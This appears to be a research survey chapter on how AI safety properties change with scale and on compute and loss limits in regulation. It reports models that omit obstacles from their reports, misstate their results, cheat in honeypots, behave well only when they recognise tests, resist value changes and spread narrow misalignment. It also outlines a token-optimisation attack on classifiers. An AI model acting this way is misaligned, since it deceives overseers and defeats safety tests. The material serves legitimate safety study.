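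Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising them. They did not test dangerous knowledge, which models this small hardly have. Medicine is also easier to mark out than, say, the parts of computer security that help only attackers.

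### Stories about AI

Web text also contains novels, news and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might learn from these texts what such an assistant is supposed to do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI.

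One had the usual web text. For another, they removed most of the text about AI, about 9% of the documents. The last two had the usual text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations. Each test question described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

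| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations they did not describe. The bad stories had a small effect that did not carry over. Removing existing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points (second row), which is the best evidence that such text does harm. This filtering also changed a tendency, which O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering to do poorly.

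All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the usual text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with added good stories did so 9% of the time, so the benefit of the good stories lasted. But the model with added bad stories also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early contact with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. They found that other ways of adding bad stories caused lasting harm, but this result goes against the simple claim that such stories make the finished model worse.

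There is some reason to doubt the test. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so scores of 40% to 51% do not show much of a preference for misbehaviour. The invented documents also nearly supplied the answers, with an average of about 2,800 documents for each question in the first set. The low score on the second set suggests that the model learned something more general, but those questions had the same format, and picking one of two answers is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training was aimed mainly at misuse and toxic text. A developer who directly targeted power-seeking and deception might gain less from the good stories.

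Adding good stories has small enough drawbacks to be worth trying anyway. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of the base model's training, and average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

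## Do larger models behave more safely or less?

Whether a larger model is safer depends on which safety property is measured, and for several properties post-training matters more than size. Larger models were once worse than smaller ones at avoiding popular misconceptions, but later became better at it. They also need fewer examples to learn to resist an attack. The newest models are better at recognising safety tests, which makes their good results harder to trust.

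The effect of a model's size on how safely it behaves is hard to isolate. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, differs from GPT-4 in data, post-training and answer length as well as scale. A clean comparison requires models of several sizes trained in the same way, such as the eight that OpenAI trained for the GPT-3 study or the open Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All of these are small by current standards, so a trend among them may not continue to the largest models.

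### Popular misconceptions

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which many people wrongly believe causes arthritis. A model that predicts web text well has learned that belief too, and the larger models in the study generally gave more false answers. In one family, the model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than the one with 125 million. The largest GPT-3 did best, answering 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

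Small models did better partly because they gave vague answers, which counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between given answers, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Differences in training can't easily explain the trend either, because the comparisons were between models in the same family.

Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for results that get worse as models grow. In 2022 McKenzie and colleagues offered prizes for tasks that showed it, and 11 of the 99 entries won. In one winning task, the model has to end a well-known saying with an unusual word, for example "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to write "fonder".

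Most of these trends did not last. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, scores fell and then rose as the models got larger. One explanation is that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task. A small model can do neither and guesses, a medium-sized one does the misleading task, and a large one can do the real task. The question about the $100 bet follows the same pattern, since models did worse on it as they got larger, until GPT-4 got it right.

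The trend on TruthfulQA also reversed, largely through post-training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and that most of the improvement came from post-training. By 2024, scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, rose with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that a developer could therefore present gains in general ability as progress in safety. TruthfulQA's questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

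A model may not report the truth even when it has the correct information. The clearest honesty problems in the newest models concern their own work. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found both of those models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whose descriptions of its solutions sometimes gave different numbers from those in its code. TruthfulQA would miss both problems because it tests answers about the world, not a model's reports of what it has just done.

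### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for it with prompts in which a user described their background and views, then asked for the model's opinion. Larger models agreed with the user more often. A model with 52 billion parameters did so over 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Reinforcement learning from human ratings did not remove the tendency, perhaps because people like being agreed with.

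Size alone does not produce sycophancy, though. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's base models and found that they were not sycophantic at any size. In Google's PaLM models, sycophancy grew with both size and instruction tuning. A little extra training on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no connection with the right answer greatly reduced it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The model was still GPT-4o, and only its further training had changed. A developer can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic without changing its size, so we can learn little about the effect of scale by comparing successive products.

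### Resisting adversarial prompts

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for wording that gets around it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether size helps. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam. They then attacked each model on examples that it had classified correctly. Their strongest attack works much like training, except that it changes the text and leaves the parameters alone:

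1. The attack program adds ten arbitrary tokens to the end of the email.
2. It runs a backward pass to estimate which replacements for those tokens would make the wrong label more likely.
3. It tries a set of promising replacements and keeps the best one.
4. It repeats this until the model gives the wrong answer or the attacker's compute runs out.

Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Pythia models share a training recipe, so this is good evidence that size alone does not reliably protect a model.

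Results for the Qwen2.5 family were similar, with one exception. When Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions with harmful requests, each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one. The chat versions had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger models had learned more from it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured how much compute each successful attack took. Attacks on larger models took more compute, but the models did not become correspondingly harder to break, and the benefit of size varied with the kind of attack. Part of the extra compute is unavoidable, because the attacker has to run the model to test each attempt, and a larger model takes more arithmetic to run.

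### Attack against defence

Adversarial training helped much more than size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of protection, but more total compute, because each round used more.

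Attackers can add compute too. For a model of fixed size, the compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time followed roughly this pattern:

attack compute ∝ (adversarial training compute)^s, with s below 1

If s is 0.6 and the defender uses ten times as much compute, the attacker needs only about four times as much to keep up. If both double their compute, the attacker gains an advantage. The attacker had this advantage at every model size that Howe and colleagues studied.

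However, larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This projection is based on classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that the attacker uses the attack the defender trained against. After training against attack text added at the end of a prompt, the larger models still resisted most attacks placed 90% of the way through, but no model of any size reliably resisted attacks placed at the beginning.

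Companies now use adversarial training on their largest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits it with raising resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and documents from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. If failures were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%.

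Newer and more capable models don't automatically become more robust. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had got worse in some respects, and it adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, or training a small classifier on its internal activations. They often report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that a random test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a random piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83 when asked directly, while people reached 0.92.

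Two studies disagree about whether this ability grows steadily with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that awareness rose with size as a power law. It left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models from three families, including Qwen, and found no such law within those families. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe result either rose and fell or just declined as models got larger. The layers where the signal was strongest did shift with size, from later ones in small models to earlier ones in large models.

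The second result is more informative about size because it comes from comparing models within the same family. A trend across families could come from differences in post-training or in how often the training text mentions tests. But a probe shows only that the information is present. A larger model might use that information more, even if it is no easier to detect with a probe.

The trend is clearer among the leading companies' models. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), a study for METR, used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two groups apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a set-up that tempts a model to misbehave. This skill is more worrying than spotting tests in general, because a model that has it could behave perfectly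 in the alignment tests and still show its full ability in the others.

Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was already highly aware. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for how often an internal awareness of being tested appeared to shape a model's choices in the company's audits. The rate was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Both companies compared successive products, so the results show that newer models are more aware, but not that size is the reason.

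### Why this weakens safety tests

Suppose a smaller model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and a larger one in 20%. Neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. The smaller model recognises half of all tests and the larger one 90%.

| | Misbehaves in real use | Recognises tests | Misbehaves in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Larger model | 20% | 90% | 2% |

The larger model is twice as dangerous but looks more than twice as safe in tests. Any trend in test results can be misleading in this way if models' awareness of being tested changes with size.

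In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. Transformer, a news site, quotes Apollo Research as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, given how often the model recognised the tests.

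In one honeypot, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

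Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, such as meeting a warning or a restriction during a task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results, and misleading it about the test's purpose made them worse. A model that thinks a test measures persistence may push past a warning that it would respect in real use. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had such a strong effect.

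More realistic tests help up to a point. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that better imitations of real working environments mostly stopped models from recognising the environment as an imitation, but the models could still recognise alignment tests from the task itself. At Google DeepMind, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) built coding tasks in the company's real research code for *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*. Gemini models rarely recognised these as tests, and they did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged it. This is better evidence than good behaviour on a test the model recognises, but it covers one kind of work at one company.

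Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check on models, because those with lower pretraining loss can do more of their work without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) both report this.

### Steadier preferences, messier failures

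A model could be dangerous because it consistently pursues a bad goal or because it behaves erratically. The results of two well-known studies seem to conflict on which becomes more likely with scale.

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species. They posed each question in both orders and tried to predict the choices by assigning each outcome a single number, its utility. This works only if the preferences are consistent, so it fails for a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles became rare among more capable models, and the utilities predicted their choices better. Some of the preferences were unwelcome. For example, larger models were more opposed to having their values changed.

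Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), studied mistakes instead. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the attempts, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. The study calls the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". Here is an invented example in which two models estimate a number whose true value is 100:

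| | Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 | 625 | 125 | 750 | 17% |
| Larger model | 88, 92, 100, 104 | 96 | 16 | 40 | 56 | 71% |

The larger model is better in every respect, including variance, but its remaining errors are less coherent.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less coherent as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were often just as incoherent, or more so. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a function. The larger networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

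The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked for single choices and averaged over repeated answers, which removes most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model can have stable preferences and still make random mistakes during a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of a random mistake at each step, it has about a 95% chance of making at least one in 300 steps.

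Both results have weaknesses as evidence about danger. Mazeika and colleagues forced models to choose, so a model with no real preference still had to pick, and a model that answers such questions consistently may not act on those answers as an agent. They also compared models from different families, using MMLU scores to measure scale. More capable models usually have more post-training, which could make their answers more consistent. Hägele and colleagues' network experiment holds the training recipe fixed, but it is a toy problem. Their measure could also miss a model that pursues one bad goal in many different ways, because its wrong answers would vary.

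For safety work, the difference between random mistakes and a consistent bad preference matters mainly because it affects how to respond. Repeating a task and comparing the attempts catches random mistakes, but not a consistent bad preference, which would appear in every attempt.

### Narrow bad training that spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the model seems to have learned about what kind of assistant it was as well as about code. Anthropic later found that models that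 learn reward hacking in training can also become more broadly misaligned.

The first results suggested that larger models are more vulnerable. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed almost no effect, and an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. But OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models or how it trained them, and the Qwen model was a coding model from another company.

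Later work found the effect in much smaller models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. After training on such text, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and larger models did so up to 40% of the time. Small models trained on insecure code had often answered ordinary questions with code or nonsense, which hid any misalignment. They had therefore seemed safer partly because they had not learned properly from their training data.

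The choice of model family can matter more than size. When Dickson trained nine Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code, they gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, about a thirtieth of GPT-4o's rate. The range in size does not account for that difference. A study could settle the question by giving the same bad examples to a family like Pythia, with the same post-training at every size, and checking that each model had learned the narrow task equally well before comparing how far the behaviour spread.

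## How do laws and company limits use measures of scale?

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models fall under their strictest safety rules. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies also agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Compute and loss are both proxies for whether a model can do serious harm, which is harder to measure.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

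A developer can calculate training compute before training starts. A company that plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens knows it will use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't test the finished model's abilities until months later.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold affects few developers. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million. Almost no university or small company spends that much on one model.

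Compute is only roughly linked to a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler, who defended compute thresholds in 2024, therefore recommended them as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination. They did not think compute alone could show that a model was dangerous.

### The thresholds

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Duties apply from | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
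| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model (including with attacks), reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report a safety incident |

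California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. METR's *Notes* list a guide for company staff that also covers Illinois's SB 315.

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in the less strict SB 53.

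Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of California's. Meta released the model before the EU duties began, so the Act gives the company until August 2027 to comply. Grok 4's training compute was about five times the California threshold. Whether Kimi K3 crosses the EU threshold depends on the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, it would cross at about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot AI used for its predecessor.

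### A model below the threshold

DeepSeek's R1 is a strong example against compute thresholds. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests in January 2025. By the usual rule, pretraining its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's would have added less than 4%. The total would be about a third of the EU threshold.

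Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Each year, better training methods make it more likely that capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the trend continued, a developer could match the performance of a model trained at that threshold three years later with about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4 times GPT-3's compute. At the slow end of the interval, the developer would need 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so models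 about as good as those the threshold was meant to cover would still fall below it. Patel and Han's results for small models fit the slower end, with compute needs falling about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025 through better data and designs together.

A fixed threshold catches more ordinary models over time. If the training compute of the largest models grows 5× a year, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year and a half. If computing power per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, a training run that costs $140 million now will cost about $19 million in five years. Whether this is a problem depends on the law's aim. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models has to raise its threshold, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to lower it.

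The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, or place a model below it under the same duties because of the model's abilities or number of users. It could have done this with a model like R1, but only after someone had noticed what the model could do. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend updates, though the legislature has to pass them.

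Another remedy is to count improvements in methods as well as increases in compute. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts a method that halves the compute needed as a doubling. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3×, effective compute grows 15× and new tests are due about every six months. Chip logs don't show effective compute, so a company has to estimate how much its methods have improved, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

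### Distillation, reinforcement learning and long answers

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵, even if a much more capable model wrote some of the text. The Commission's guidelines partly account for this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes only about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the total would still be far below the threshold.

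New York's legislature tried to close the gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause.

Reinforcement learning is formally a smaller problem, because California and the EU both count compute from later training. But a little reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model usually takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a company turned another developer's base model into a reasoning model with as little reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had, it would stay far below that threshold.

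None of the thresholds includes the compute a model uses to answer questions. That compute would be hard to regulate before release, since users decide how long the model runs. The cost offers some protection, because anyone who wants 100 times as much compute for an answer has to pay for it. But this protection is weak against a state or a rich criminal group, and it weakens further as prices fall.

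### A limit on loss

Unlike compute, pretraining loss reflects better methods, because a model that learns more from the same compute has a lower loss. Pachocki argued for using this loss to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program or a person reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects models with losses of 0.68 to 0.70 to bring new abilities that current tests may not cover, and to make current methods of checking models less reliable.

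He has since become blunter, telling *MIT Technology Review* that "we must establish a stopping point," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Pachocki named four difficulties himself, which Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, list in their analysis:

1. **Losses are hard to compare between companies.** Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same code equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company's vocabulary cuts the code into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A common limit of 0.65 would stop only the second company.
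2. **Loss is detached from practical tests.** A loss of 0.70 does not tell a developer which dangerous abilities to look for or which safeguards to add.
3. **Loss leaves out progress after pretraining.** Reinforcement learning and longer answers can make a model much more capable without changing its base model's loss.
4. **The floor is unknown.** Nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go, so a limit set too low might never take effect.

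The first difficulty is the easiest to solve. Companies could measure loss per character, and Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. The test set would have to stay secret, because training on it would lower a company's loss without improving its model. Larsen and colleagues see the second and fourth difficulties as questions of when to apply a limit, and they aren't very worried about these because they already want development to slow down.

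### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered in December that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can shift it by changing how they set up training or format the test. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

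The third drawback goes further than Pachocki's own list, because it means a loss limit could do harm as well as fail. Reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to learn reward hacking. If the limit led a company to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the resulting model might be about as capable but more prone to reward hacking.

How much this matters depends on how far reinforcement learning can get without better base models. Ivanov found that in open-weight models, ability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as ability overall. He therefore estimated that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval of 35% to 75% of the earlier speed. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into post-training, which could make the slowdown smaller. But better base models also make reinforcement learning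 work better, so its gains might shrink after a few years at a fixed loss. No one has observed a leading company under such a limit, and Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to closed models.

Kaplan proposes instead to track a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Above all, he wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build more capable successors and people lose track of the process. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

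Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three related measurements for the public: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would make the measurements more credible, but they are harder to define than loss. Two evaluators should get the same loss from the same model and text, but they could reasonably disagree about how much of a research result an AI contributed.

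### Gaming and stored-up progress

Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no models with a lower loss for at least a few months. Their first worry is that a company could game the limit by raising a model's loss without making it less capable. An auditor would easily notice a crude trick, such as a model that never writes the letter Z, but a company might find subtler ones. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and examine the data, and might also have to train the model a little further to see whether its loss drops sharply.

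Even an honest auditor would find some cases unclear. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden ones. Either method could change the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction, and it would be hard to tell whether the change was progress, gaming or neither.

A bigger worry is that research would continue while the limit was in force. Suppose a company's methods improve 3× a year and its available compute grows 5×. After a one-year pause, its first new model could use 15× as much effective compute as its last one, so much of the delayed progress would arrive at once. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods during the pause. The same problem affects most ways of slowing AI down, including limits on compute.

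Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that stored-up progress makes a pause harmful only if the later jump does more damage than the extra time prevents. The companies might also avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually or keeping it for good. On gaming and reinforcement learning, they expect a first standard to be easier to extend than to create. An incomplete limit would do net harm mainly if it took the place of a better one, which they consider a smaller risk than having no standard.

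Larsen and Dean (2026) would prefer a limit that also restricts research on pretraining methods. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for this work and 19% to serve customers. Under a fairly strict cap, the first share falls to 19% and the second rises to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year.

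A cap of this kind also covers reinforcement learning and small experiments, which a threshold for individual models misses. But it requires much more detailed auditing. Companies would have to log every job on their chips, and someone would have to decide whether each one counts as capabilities research. In the longer web version, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

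### What the companies have agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the loss proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to thezvi, Altman said that the companies had agreed in the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that discussing loss could help.

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at each company:

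- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The reported terms include no limit on loss or compute, though the meetings could produce a loss limit. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws.

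### Compute, loss and tests of ability

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Before training | During pretraining | Mostly after training |
| Catches | Large, expensive training runs | Better methods and data, as well as more compute | Gains from any stage of training |
| Misses | Better methods, distillation, long answers | Post-training, long answers | Abilities that nobody tested for or managed to bring out |
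| Easiest ways to cheat | Leave some training out of the count | Raise the loss on the test text | Use weak prompts, or train the model to fail |
| Needed for verification | Records of chips and running time | The base model and a secret test set | Skilled testers, realistic tasks and full access |

A limit based on loss alone would be risky, because it would not have registered the gains from GPT-4o to o3, which showed up in tests of ability. In 2026, however, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster while the main ability indexes showed no break in trend. Pachocki suspects that the lower loss reflects abilities that current tests do not cover. If he is right, the faster fall in loss was a warning that the test results did not provide.

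Loss also takes the least work to calculate of the three. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one H100. It is harder to check that the company has handed over the right base model, has not seen the test text and has not raised the loss on purpose. Verifying compute requires less access to the model but more to the company's chips and records. Tests of ability take the most work, and they are getting harder to trust as models get better at recognising them.

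The EU AI Act already combines two of these measures by requiring developers to test the abilities of models that cross its compute threshold. Pachocki and Kaplan both want several measurements too, so they disagree mostly about how much to rely on loss. The condition for lifting a limit may be harder to agree on. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, but the companies would still need a way to show that it works on models more capable than any they have monitored before.
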